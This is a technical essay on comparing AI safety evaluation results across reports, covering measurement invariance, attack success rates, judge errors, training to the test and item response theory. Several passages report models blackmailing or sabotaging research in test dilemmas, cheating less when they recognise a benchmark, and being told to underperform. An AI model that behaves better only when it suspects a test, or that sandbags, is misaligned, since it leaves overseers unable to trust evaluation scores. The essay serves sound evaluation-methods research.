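- the raw effect on each suite, in that suite's points, with its standard error
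- each group's size, and its mean and standard deviation on each suite
- the number used as each denominator, and the runs or models it came from
- the weight and direction of each suite in the index, any scaling limits, and the index's standard deviation if the report standardised it again
- the covariance matrix of the suite scores, separately for treated and untreated runs
- each suite's reliability, how the researchers estimated it, and which judges the estimate covers
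- the exact versions of the prompts, scoring rule and judge

A table with every run's raw score on every suite would replace most of this list. With 40 runs and three suites, the table would have only 120 numbers, and other researchers could use it to recalculate the effects with any denominator or weights.

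## When the same suite means the same thing in two reports

Raw effects avoid the problems of standardising, but two reports can use suites with the same name and still measure differently. One may use a newer version of the judge, or test models trained on similar prompts. Comparing results requires measurement invariance, which means that the suite turns the latent property into a score in the same way in every group. *Position* (2025), a critique of giving AI models tests designed for people, calls this a necessary condition for valid comparisons between populations. The condition matters even within one company. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) points out that when a developer calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on evaluations someone built.

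### Equal loadings, intercepts and error variances

Measurement invariance comes in levels, and each level allows more comparisons than the one before:

| What is equal in both groups | Usual name | What readers can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Loadings | Metric invariance | Effects in points, and how much models differ in the property |
| Loadings and intercepts | Scalar invariance | Average levels of safety as well |
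| Loadings, intercepts and error variances | Strict invariance | Reliabilities and standardised effects as well, if the latent spread is also equal |

Suppose two reports test the same method on suite A. In both, the average η is 2 for untreated runs and 2.5 for treated ones. The first report's judge gives the suite an intercept of 4 and a loading of 1. The table shows what the second report would find with three different judges:

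| Judge in the second report | Intercept | Loading | Untreated average | Treated average | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in the first report | 4 | 1 | 6.0 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| Stricter by a constant 0.8 points | 3.2 | 1 | 5.2 | 5.7 | 0.5 |
| Less responsive to η | 4 | 0.8 | 5.6 | 6.0 | 0.4 |

The stricter judge lowers both averages equally, so the measured effect is still correct. But anyone who compared the second report's treated runs (5.7) with the first report's untreated runs (6.0) would conclude that the method makes models less safe. The less responsive judge makes both comparisons wrong, because it shrinks the measured effect and scores the treated runs no higher than the first report's untreated runs. A judge that is only noisier would not change any of these averages.

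Leaderboards compare levels, so they need equal intercepts as well as equal loadings. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) argues that differences in average scores can't be interpreted until researchers have shown that both are equal, and that comparing different AI models is as demanding as comparing models with people.

An effect within one report is also a comparison of levels, between treated and untreated runs. The suite therefore has to work the same way in both groups, as the exclusion assumption ensures. If it does, equal loadings are enough to compare effects across two reports.

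### When attack success rates can be compared

An attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which attempts to get past a model's safeguards succeed. Benchmarks use the term for several different quantities. In Solanke's catalogue, some count every success, some count only distinct strategies, and others grade successes by severity.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions that together make attack success rates comparable. The quantities the rates estimate must be comparable, and each rate must be a valid measurement of its quantity. A medical trial that compared three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another would fail the first condition, however many patients it had. In practice, both reports need the same definition of harm, the same population of prompts, the same rule for counting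 successes and a judge that is equally accurate for both.

The counting rule can matter more than anything about the model. If a model gives a harmful answer with probability p on each independent try, the chance of at least one harmful answer in K tries is:

1 − (1 − p)^K

If each try has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 392 tries succeeds is about 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues took the number 392 from a published comparison that reported a success rate of 89% for a method given 392 tries per prompt and 31% for a method given one. Because the number of tries differed, these figures don't show which method is more effective.

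Counting rules also distort the measured effect of safety training. If training halves p from 1% to 0.5%, the one-try rate falls by half a percentage point, but the 392-try rate falls by about 12 points, from 98% to 86%.

Readers can't convert between one-try and many-try rates from averages alone. Suppose one model always gives a harmful answer to a fifth of the prompts and never to the rest, while another has a 20% chance of giving one on every prompt. Both have a one-try rate of 20%. If the rate instead counts prompts that get at least one harmful answer in 392 tries, the first model's is still 20%, but the second's is almost 100%. Converting between the rates requires the results for each prompt. Chouldechova and colleagues note that researchers often can't correct these problems afterwards unless they kept very detailed records.

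Prompts can also fail to represent the harm they are supposed to test. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 prompts intended to violate AI companies' usage policies. They judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten prompts about political activities. Seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. A high success rate in this category is therefore poor evidence that a model is unsafe, and a report that used only clear violations would measure something different.

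### How a judge's mistakes change the intercept and the loading

For one try per prompt, Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for how a judge's mistakes affect the measured rate. It can be rearranged as follows:

expected measured rate = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × true rate

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful responses that the judge labels harmful, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless responses that it labels harmful. The share of all responses labeled harmful is therefore a linear function of the share that are actually harmful, with FPR as the intercept and TPR − FPR as the loading.

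In their example, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of each system's responses, but the measured rates are 60% and 46%. These figures imply a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 for the first system, and 0.76 and 0.16 for the second. The loading is 0.60 for both, so only the intercept differs. A method that lowered the true rate by ten points would lower the measured rate by six points for either system, so its effects on the two systems would be comparable even though their measured rates are not.

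Solving the formula for the true rate gives a correction:

true rate = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Both systems then come out at 50%, but the evaluator needs hand-labelled responses from each system to estimate the two error rates. With 100 harmful and 100 harmless responses per system, uncertainty about these rates alone would give the corrected difference a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points. The evaluator would then have reason to doubt the apparent 14-point gap, but couldn't detect a gap of five points.

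Unequal error rates also occur in practice. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, a mistake they rarely made with other models. Using the same judge in both reports therefore doesn't guarantee that their results are comparable. If a training method made models behave like Claude 2.1 in this respect, the judge's errors could hide a real improvement.

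### Training to the test

A training method can also change what a suite measures without affecting the judge. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied tests that put a model in a fictional ethical dilemma where it can misbehave, for example by blackmailing someone or sabotaging research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases on average.

Kutasov and colleagues first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in dilemmas very similar to those in the test, which lowered the misbehaviour rate only to 15%. Examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasoning lowered it to about 3%, and a larger set of these lowered it to about 1%. But training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. They call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing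 it much in general.

Another dataset consisted of conversations in which a user faced a dilemma and the AI gave advice. It produced the same improvement on the test with about one twenty-eighth as much data, and the resulting model also did better on the audit. If one report had covered the first dataset and another the second, and both had included only the test results, readers would have thought the methods equally good.

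In the measurement model, training to the test raises a suite's score at a given η, so runs trained this way have a higher intercept. It may also lower the loading by pushing most runs to the suite's ceiling. This account depends on defining η as the tendency to behave well in general. For a narrow problem, such as one known way around a model's safeguards, Kutasov and colleagues consider direct training sensible because the test then covers most of what the developer wants to fix.

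The audit is also an imperfect measure of η, because it covers a finite set of failures and this comparison used an older version. But evidence from released models supports its results. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such dilemmas, had a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations very different from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. A report on a safety method should therefore describe how closely the training data resembled each suite.

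### Models that recognise a test

Models can also behave differently because they recognise a test, even if they have never trained on anything like it. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, draws on pre-release tests of models. In 96% of runs of one of these tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

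That figure doesn't measure how often the suspicion changed the model's behaviour. Anthropic's audit comes closer, because it uses the model's internal states to judge whether awareness of a test influenced a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this happened in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether these choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much. Without that estimate, readers can't correct the scores for the effect of test awareness.

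A small experiment shows how much this could matter. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave two models a task that invited cheating, with and without a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour:

| Model | Cheating rate without the line | Cheating rate with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |
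| Difference | 23 points | 46 points |

Adding one sentence to the prompt doubled the apparent improvement from one model version to the next. peralice calls the result very tentative, and it comes from a single task. Still, if a suite's prompts already contain a similar cue, the suite will overstate the newer model's progress.

Awareness of being evaluated can make scores worse as well as better. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in OpenAI's agent safety tests with comparable decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling the agent only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but stating the test's objective changed the success rate substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated objective was correct. This may partly explain peralice's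 result, because the added line also hinted at what the benchmark measured. The error depends on what a model thinks the test is for, so evaluators can't remove it by subtracting a fixed amount from every score.

Whether a suite means the same thing in two reports also depends on which models each report covers and when they were released. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being evaluated to nearly the level of US models within a few months. Two groups of models released in the same year may therefore respond differently to the same suite.

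Experts with access to the same tests can disagree about what an improvement means. Anthropic and AISI both found that newer models behaved better than Claude Mythos 5, but they disagreed about whether the cause was better training or awareness of being evaluated, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). If the cause was better training, η rose, but if it was awareness of being evaluated, the scores could have risen with no change in how the models behave in real use.

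### Why unlike suites help

Adding suites with the same flaw makes a wrong answer look more certain. Suppose a safety training method has a latent effect of 0.5 but also makes models better at recognising tests, which raises the score on every suite by 0.3 points on suite A's scale. Each suite is as noisy as suite A, the errors are otherwise independent, and the developer uses the paired design with 20 pairs. The estimated effect averages 0.8 however many suites the index contains. But the 95% confidence interval around 0.8 narrows from about 0.3–1.3 with one suite to about 0.6–1.0 with ten, so it no longer includes the true effect.

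If only one of ten equally weighted suites had the flaw, the index would be off by just 0.03. Fu and Green therefore recommend a diverse set of measures. For a safety index, choosing suites that could be wrong for different reasons is more important than covering different topics. Ten suites on ten kinds of harm will share a flaw if they all use the same judge and all look like tests. A better set might combine a fixed suite, an audit that the developers never used to guide training, and decisions from real use, with hand-checked labels for at least one of them.

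Decisions from real use also have drawbacks, since users may ask different things of the treated and untreated models, and some harms may hardly ever occur. But a flaw in this evidence is unlikely to affect the fixed suite in the same way, so agreement between real use and the suite is more convincing than agreement between two similar suites.

### Testing for equal measurement

The usual test compares versions of the measurement model in which more and more parameters must be equal across groups. The groups could be treated and untreated runs, or the cohorts of two reports. With three suites and two groups, the analyst proceeds as follows:

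1. Fit the model in each group separately, with suite A's loading set to 1 in both.
2. Fit it again with the other two loadings equal across groups. The fit can't improve. If the loadings really are equal, twice the fall in the log-likelihood follows approximately a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom, so a value above 5.99 is significant at the 5% level.
3. Require equal intercepts as well, but let the average η differ between groups. This adds two restrictions and has the same threshold.
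4. Require equal error variances. This adds three restrictions, and the threshold is 7.81.

*Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (2026) applied the second step to a survey of 1,343 people about using language models for emotional support. The test across age groups gave a p-value of 0.354, and the researchers concluded that the questions worked identically for everyone. A non-significant result can't prove that, although it is stronger evidence with 1,343 people than with 20 models. Comparing the average trust of younger and older people also requires equal intercepts, in addition to equal loadings.

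The other test is the earlier check of whether effects are proportional to loadings. If training to the test added 0.3 points to suite A in the running example, the rescaled effects would be 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5 instead of 0.5 on every suite. Fu and Green note that the latent model is a restricted version of a simpler analysis that estimates a separate effect for each suite. A developer can therefore test the restriction and, if it fails, report the separate effects instead of the index.

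Neither test can detect a flaw that is proportional to the loadings. If a second report found effects of 0.4, 0.8 and 0.2, the method might have worked less well, or a new judge might have made all three suites less responsive.

### How weak the tests are with few models

Forty training runs are too few for either test to find moderate flaws reliably. With 20 runs per group, and even if the developer knows the loadings exactly, the gap between the rescaled effects on A and B has a standard error of about 0.24. If suite A has the flaw of 0.3 points, the developer would find a significant difference less than a quarter of the time, and would need about 105 runs per group to have an 80% chance of finding one.

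Changes in a loading are even harder to detect. If suite A's loading falls from 1 to 0.8 between two reports with 40 runs each, the chi-square test would detect the change about one time in ten. An 80% chance of detecting it would require roughly 650 runs per report. A large shift in an intercept is much easier to detect. If only suite A's judge became stricter by 0.8 points, a comparison of A with B would have a standard error of about 0.17 and would almost always detect the change, again assuming known loadings.

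Cohorts of released models have similar problems. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* cites a requirement of more than 100 cases for a valid factor analysis, and a comparison of two groups would need about that many in each. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) tested 25 models on 240 questionnaire items. Its five factors were nearly the same in random halves of the data, with a similarity of at least 0.957, where 1 means identical. But leaving out OpenAI's four models lowered the similarity for one factor to 0.611. With so few models, a difference between two cohorts' loadings could easily come from which companies they include.

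Adding more models would help only partly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) doubts that standard latent-factor statistics apply to language models as they do to people, and warns that a factor can accidentally capture model scale. If one cohort contains mostly small models and the other mostly large ones, unequal loadings might reflect model size rather than a change in the suite.

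Checking the judge directly takes less work, because the sample consists of responses instead of models. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each tested system. An evaluator would need about 140 hand-labelled harmless responses from each system to have an 80% chance of distinguishing false positive rates of 0.30 and 0.16. For a safety method, the two systems would be a treated and an untreated model, and the labellers shouldn't know which model produced each response. Such a check can't detect training to the test or awareness of being evaluated, since the judge may label every response correctly in both cases. To detect these, the developer needs evidence from outside the suite, such as a held-out audit or behaviour in real use.

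## Putting different suites on one scale

Two reports may have no suite in common. If one developer tests a method on suite A and another tests a different method on suite B, comparing the methods requires knowing how many points on B correspond to one point on A. Psychometricians call finding this correspondence "linking" and have long done it for exams whose questions change from year to year.

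### Shared models or shared prompts

In a shared-model design, researchers run some of the same models through both suites. Any difference between a shared model's two scores then comes from the suites or from noise. In a shared-item design, each report tests only its own models, but both suites contain some of the same prompts, scored by the same judge. These shared prompts act as an anchor suite.

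Shared prompts suit experiments on training methods, because developers rarely give outsiders access to their internal training runs. Shared models work better when publishers keep their prompts secret so that nobody can train on them. Both designs need measurement invariance, which means that whatever the reports share must measure the same thing in the same way in each report. For example, if one developer has trained on the shared prompts, those prompts are an easier test for its models.

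### A link from six models

Suppose researchers run six released models through suites A and B of the running example:

| Model | Suite A | Suite B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | 11 |
| 4 | 6 | 13 |
| 5 | 7 | 17 |
| 6 | 8 | 17 |
| Mean | 5 | 12 |
| Variance | 5.6 | 20.8 |

Regressing B on A gives a slope of 1.82, which noise in A has flattened. The ratio of the standard deviations is 1.93, but this is right only if the suites are equally reliable. Since the error variances are known to be 0.5 and 0.4, the researchers can subtract them first:

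points on B per point on A = √[(20.8 − 0.4) / (5.6 − 0.5)] = 2

A score on B then converts to A's scale as 5 + (score on B − 12)/2. With only six models, the slope of 2 has a standard error of about 0.3.

Now suppose the first report finds that its method raises scores on A by 0.5 points, and the second finds that its method raises scores on B by 1.6 points. Both used the paired design with 20 pairs. The second effect is 0.8 in suite A's points, and its standard error has two parts:

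- from the experiment: 0.24 / 2 = 0.12
- from the link: 0.8 × 0.3 / 2 = 0.12

Together they make 0.17. The difference between the methods is 0.3 with a standard error of 0.29, so the second method may not be better. The link's error matters little here, because the standard error would still be 0.26 without it. But if both experiments had 200 pairs, the link's error would raise the standard error from 0.08 to 0.15, and more training runs would help little.

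Comparing levels of safety also requires the means, and the conversion becomes less precise for scores further from them. A score of 12 on B converts to 5 on A with a standard error of about 0.3, but a score of 18 converts to 8 with a standard error of about 0.55. Choosing shared models with twice the spread in η improves the slope estimate about as much as testing four times as many models.

Links between real tests are often this imprecise. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compares two versions of a test from the research organisation METR that estimates the length of task an AI system can complete half the time. Across the seven systems with results on both versions, the slope of new results against old on a logarithmic scale was 1.21 (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.39), so a doubling on the old version corresponded to a 2.3-fold increase on the new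 one. Costa calculates that seven systems give an 80% chance of detecting a stretch of about 25% in the logarithmic scale, and that detecting a 10% stretch would take about 31 systems with the same spread and noise.

### When no calculation can link two reports

Suppose the reports share no models and no prompts, and nobody knows suite B's loading. The first report finds an effect of 0.5 on A, and the second finds an effect of 1.0 on B. If B's loading is 2, the methods are equally effective. If it is 1, the second method is twice as effective as the first, and if it is 4, half as effective. All three values fit the second report's data equally well, because halving every model's η offsets a doubling of the loading. Testing more models or adding more suites to the second report wouldn't help, because that would show only how its own suites relate to each other.

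Comparing effects across two suites requires at least two shared models, because a single point can't determine the slope of the line that converts one suite's scores to the other's. Standardising the scores within each cohort helps only if both cohorts have the same spread on the underlying trait.

Software may return an answer even when the data barely link the things being compared. In *Model or Scaffold?*, Bulut (2026) analysed 166 runs of coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. Each run combined a language model with a scaffold, the program that gives the model its tools and prompts. Of the 111 models, 93 appeared with only one scaffold, so the data could seldom separate the model's effect from the scaffold's. The analysis still attributed 38% of the variance in ability to scaffolds. When Bulut kept only the 35 runs in which every model had at least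 two scaffolds and every scaffold at least two models, the share fell to 14%. For most runs in the full data, the split between model and scaffold had come mainly from the analysis's prior assumptions. Anyone who combines many suites should likewise check which ones share enough models before trusting the scale.

### Difficulty and discrimination

Item response theory models each prompt separately instead of each suite. In the two-parameter version, the chance that a model with latent property η passes a prompt is:

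P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(η − b)))

A prompt's difficulty b is the value of η at which a model has a 50% chance of passing. Its discrimination a is how steeply that chance rises around b. If b = 0, a model at η = 1 passes 73% of the time when a = 1 and 88% when a = 2. A prompt with discrimination near zero barely distinguishes safe models from unsafe ones.

The formula depends only on a(η − b), so the scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 3 to every η and every b changes no prediction, and neither does doubling them all while halving every a. Software usually fixes the zero and unit by giving the tested models an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Two cohorts fitted separately will then both average 0, even if one is much safer.

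Shared prompts can put the two fits on one scale. Suppose three prompts have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1 in the first report, and 0, 0.5 and 1 in the second. Multiplying the second set by 2 and subtracting 1 reproduces the first. The same conversion turns an η of 1.5 in the second report into 2. A latent effect of 0.4 only doubles, to 0.8, because subtracting a constant doesn't change an effect. Estimated difficulties don't match this neatly, so a common method chooses the multiplier and constant that give the shared prompts' difficulties the same mean and standard deviation in both reports.

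Suites can also be put on one scale through shared models. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) had too many prompts to fit at once, so it divided them into groups of at least 100 and fitted each group separately. It could then join the groups into one scale because the same models had answered every prompt.

### Ceilings

Item response theory also shows why a percentage point gained near the ceiling reflects a larger improvement than one gained in the middle. The table shows how much the pass rate rises when a method raises η by 0.5, for two suites whose prompts all have a discrimination of 1. Every prompt in the first suite has a difficulty of 0, while the second suite is split evenly between prompts with difficulties of −2 and 2.

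| Change in η | Equally difficult prompts | Half easy, half hard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 12.2 points | 5.3 points |
| 2 to 2.5 | 4.3 points | 6.5 points |
| 4 to 4.5 | 0.7 points | 2.2 points |

On the first suite, the same improvement looks about 17 times as large in a weak model as in a very safe one. Raw effects from two reports can therefore differ just because one developer started with safer models, even if both reports use the suite in the same way.

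Converting pass rates to log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), removes this distortion for the first suite, where the gain becomes 0.5 in every row. For the second suite the gains become 0.21, 0.37 and 0.48, so the conversion overcorrects. Whether one test looks like a stretched version of another can also depend on the scale. Costa compared six systems' scores on the knowledge test MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, and found a slope of 0.98 in log-odds but 1.31 in percentage points. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) fits a separate rising curve for each benchmark on a shared ability scale, which avoids choosing a fixed conversion in advance.

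A suite's score is more linear when its items vary in difficulty, as the second column of results shows. In Fu and Green's simulation, sums of more pass/fail items came closer to a straight line, but the items also varied widely in difficulty. That variety probably explains much of the result, because a thousand equally difficult prompts would have the same ceiling as ten. Their proof assumes that each item's expected score is already linear in η, so it shows that noise averages out but doesn't show that curvature does.

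Prompts that nearly every model passes also carry little information. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) measures the information as 4p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate. The result is 1 at a pass rate of 50%, 0.19 at 95% and 0.04 at 99%.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins 41 benchmarks

The research group Epoch AI maintains the largest public scale of this kind, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which grew out of the work of Ho and colleagues. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the ECI combines 41 benchmarks, linked by the models that have results on several of them. It applies the same S-shaped curve as above to whole benchmarks instead of single prompts. In an example from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty but different slopes. Raising the expected score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and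 about 13 on ARC-AGI.

Epoch AI fixes the ECI scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Every other model's uncertainty interval describes its position relative to those two. Epoch AI warns that new data can shift a model's score even if nobody has retested that model, and that it may revisit the two reference points. A quoted ECI score should therefore include its date.

The choice of benchmarks seems to matter little when measuring capability. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compares the ECI with an index built from different benchmarks and finds a correlation of 0.95 across 118 model versions. A high correlation is easier to get when models vary widely in capability, so the two indexes could still give different results for models of similar capability.

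A safety version would be harder to build because it would need a separate scale for each property, since safety benchmarks reflect at least two or three factors. Epoch AI's model allows only positive slopes, so it couldn't place a refusal suite and an over-refusal suite on the same scale if models that do better on one suite do worse on the other.

The suites would also need to be harder, so that fewer models score near the maximum. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 0.1 and 0.9. None of the six models with HELM Safety scores from November 2025 would qualify on those scores alone, because all of them scored at least 0.92 on four of the five tests. Evaluators would have to run many models on the same suites under the same conditions, with one fixed judge. The two reference models should differ clearly in safety and have downloadable weights, so that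 no company can withdraw them.

Epoch AI also has indexes for single domains. For cybersecurity, which its main index hardly covered, it added 34 benchmarks and refitted the whole scale. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the method scales every domain index to rise at the same overall pace as the general one. The indexes therefore can't show whether models are improving faster in mathematics or in programming. Separate scales for refusal and truthfulness, both tied to the same two models, would have the same limitation.

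### Shorter tests that adapt to the model

Once evaluators know each prompt's difficulty and discrimination, they can test new models with far fewer prompts. In an adaptive test, they update the estimate of η after each answer and choose the unused prompt with the highest value of a²P(1 − P). This rule favours prompts that separate models sharply and that the tested model has about an even chance of passing.

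Spagliardi and colleagues, in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, tried this on six safety benchmarks. They estimated the prompts' parameters from some of the models, tested ten others, and repeated this for 70 to 100 random splits of the models. The table shows how many prompts the adaptive test needed for a rank correlation of 0.90 with the full benchmark, and how well the same number of randomly chosen prompts did.

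| Benchmark | All prompts | Prompts used | Adaptive | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | over 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

Adaptive selection needs far fewer prompts on most benchmarks, but it did no better than random selection on HarmBench. On SafetyBench it did not reach 0.90, while about 556 randomly chosen prompts did. It may have done badly there because only 29 models had SafetyBench results, which left 19 for estimating the parameters of more than 11,000 prompts.

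Ranking very different models is also easier than measuring what a training method does. Six well-chosen prompts with a discrimination of 2 would give each model a standard error of about 0.4, nearly as large as the effect in the running example. Since each model answers different prompts, readers can't compare the raw pass rates. Spagliardi and colleagues recommend a fixed subset when comparability matters more than precision. The best fixed subsets were almost as short, cutting 80 to 99.8% of the prompts on benchmarks where the method worked.

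They also found that item response theory can separate models near a ceiling. On Anthropic Red Team, 67 of 77 models scored above 0.95, but their estimated η ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Differences at the top of that range depend on very few answers. If a model fails one of 1,000 prompts, its log-odds of passing are 6.9, and a second failure would lower them to 6.2.

### Too few models for too many prompts

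AI evaluators have thousands of prompts and a few dozen models, the reverse of exam boards, which may have thousands of students and a few dozen questions. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects item response estimates. It simulated answers under three item response models, using realistic prompt parameters and ability distributions from six benchmarks, and compared four estimation methods across 18,000 conditions. The classical methods could become infeasible on large benchmarks. The faster ones could give unreliable rankings and prompt parameters when there were few models or when abilities were not normally distributed, for example because models formed clusters.

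Bulut reports that 30 models are too few to recover prompt parameters well. By a simple calculation, a prompt's estimated difficulty would have a standard error of about 0.37 even if all 30 models had an η close to the true difficulty and the prompt's discrimination were known to be 1. Adding prompts wouldn't reduce this error, because each new prompt has its own unknown difficulty.

According to Bulut, Jiang and colleagues recommend that researchers simulate data from their fitted model and check whether the analysis recovers the values they put in. A developer with 40 training runs is safer taking prompt parameters from a much larger cohort. Li and colleagues estimated parameters from more than 3,000 models on a public leaderboard and found that the parameters transferred reasonably well to model families left out of the estimation. Those tests measured capability and truthfulness, and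 the parameters of safety prompts may be less stable because developers train directly on similar requests.

### Publishing every answer

Researchers can use prompts as links only if reports include a result for each prompt. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in a different *Position* paper from the one that critiques human tests, argue that evaluators should routinely release this item-level data. Evaluators can't tell from a rising average whether models have improved, the test has become too easy or its prompts have leaked into training data. RealToxicityPrompts, a popular test of toxic language, could no longer separate several versions of GPT by 2023, but safety researchers were still using it after 2024.

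Item-level data would also keep a benchmark's weight in scales like the ECI from depending on how the benchmark happens to be divided. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even though the answers would be the same. They used benchmark averages because many publishers release only those.

Two public collections are meant to fill this gap. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues started OpenEval, and *Every Eval Ever* (2026) describes a shared format and repository and fits item response models to three of the repository's datasets. Those datasets cover only 46 to 69 AI models each, so they have the same shortage. A safety developer would have only a small dataset to share, since 40 runs on a suite of 440 prompts produce 17,600 passes and failures. To avoid leaking dangerous or secret prompts, the developer could publish a code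 for each prompt instead of its text.

### Keeping the scale stable

A link describes two suites at one point in time, and it can fail when either one changes. Leaked prompts are a common risk. Suppose two reports share 50 prompts, and ten of them leak before the second report, becoming one unit easier for the models tested in it. The average difficulty of the shared prompts falls by 0.2 units, and the link makes every model in the second report look 0.2 units safer than it is. Researchers could detect this with item-level data, because after linking, the ten leaked prompts would look 0.8 units easier than before and the other 40 would look 0.2 units harder. They could then drop the ten and link again.

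An evaluator who replaces a judge can score the same stored responses with the old and new judges, which links the two scales more precisely than fresh runs would. The responses have to come from models of different safety levels, because a few hundred responses from one model would show whether the new judge scores higher or lower on average, but not whether it widens or narrows the gaps between models.

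The tested model can change too, since a company can update it without changing its name. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared a model's answers with its earlier answers to the same prompts. The comparison detected 94 to 97% of runs in which someone had switched the model or told it to underperform throughout. Without such a check, a switched model could corrupt any link that relied on that model.

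A scale can also have several versions with similar names. Anthropic (2026) published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview on April 7 and revised it the next day, partly to distinguish its internal version of the ECI from the public leaderboard.

Errors build up when each version of a suite is linked only to the one before. If every link has an independent uncertainty of 15%, an effect converted through four of them has an uncertainty of about 30%. Linking each new version directly to the first avoids this, but requires models that researchers can still run years later. Open-weight models, which researchers can download, are the obvious choice, but Costa's sample had METR results for 26 closed models and for none of its 35 open-weight models.
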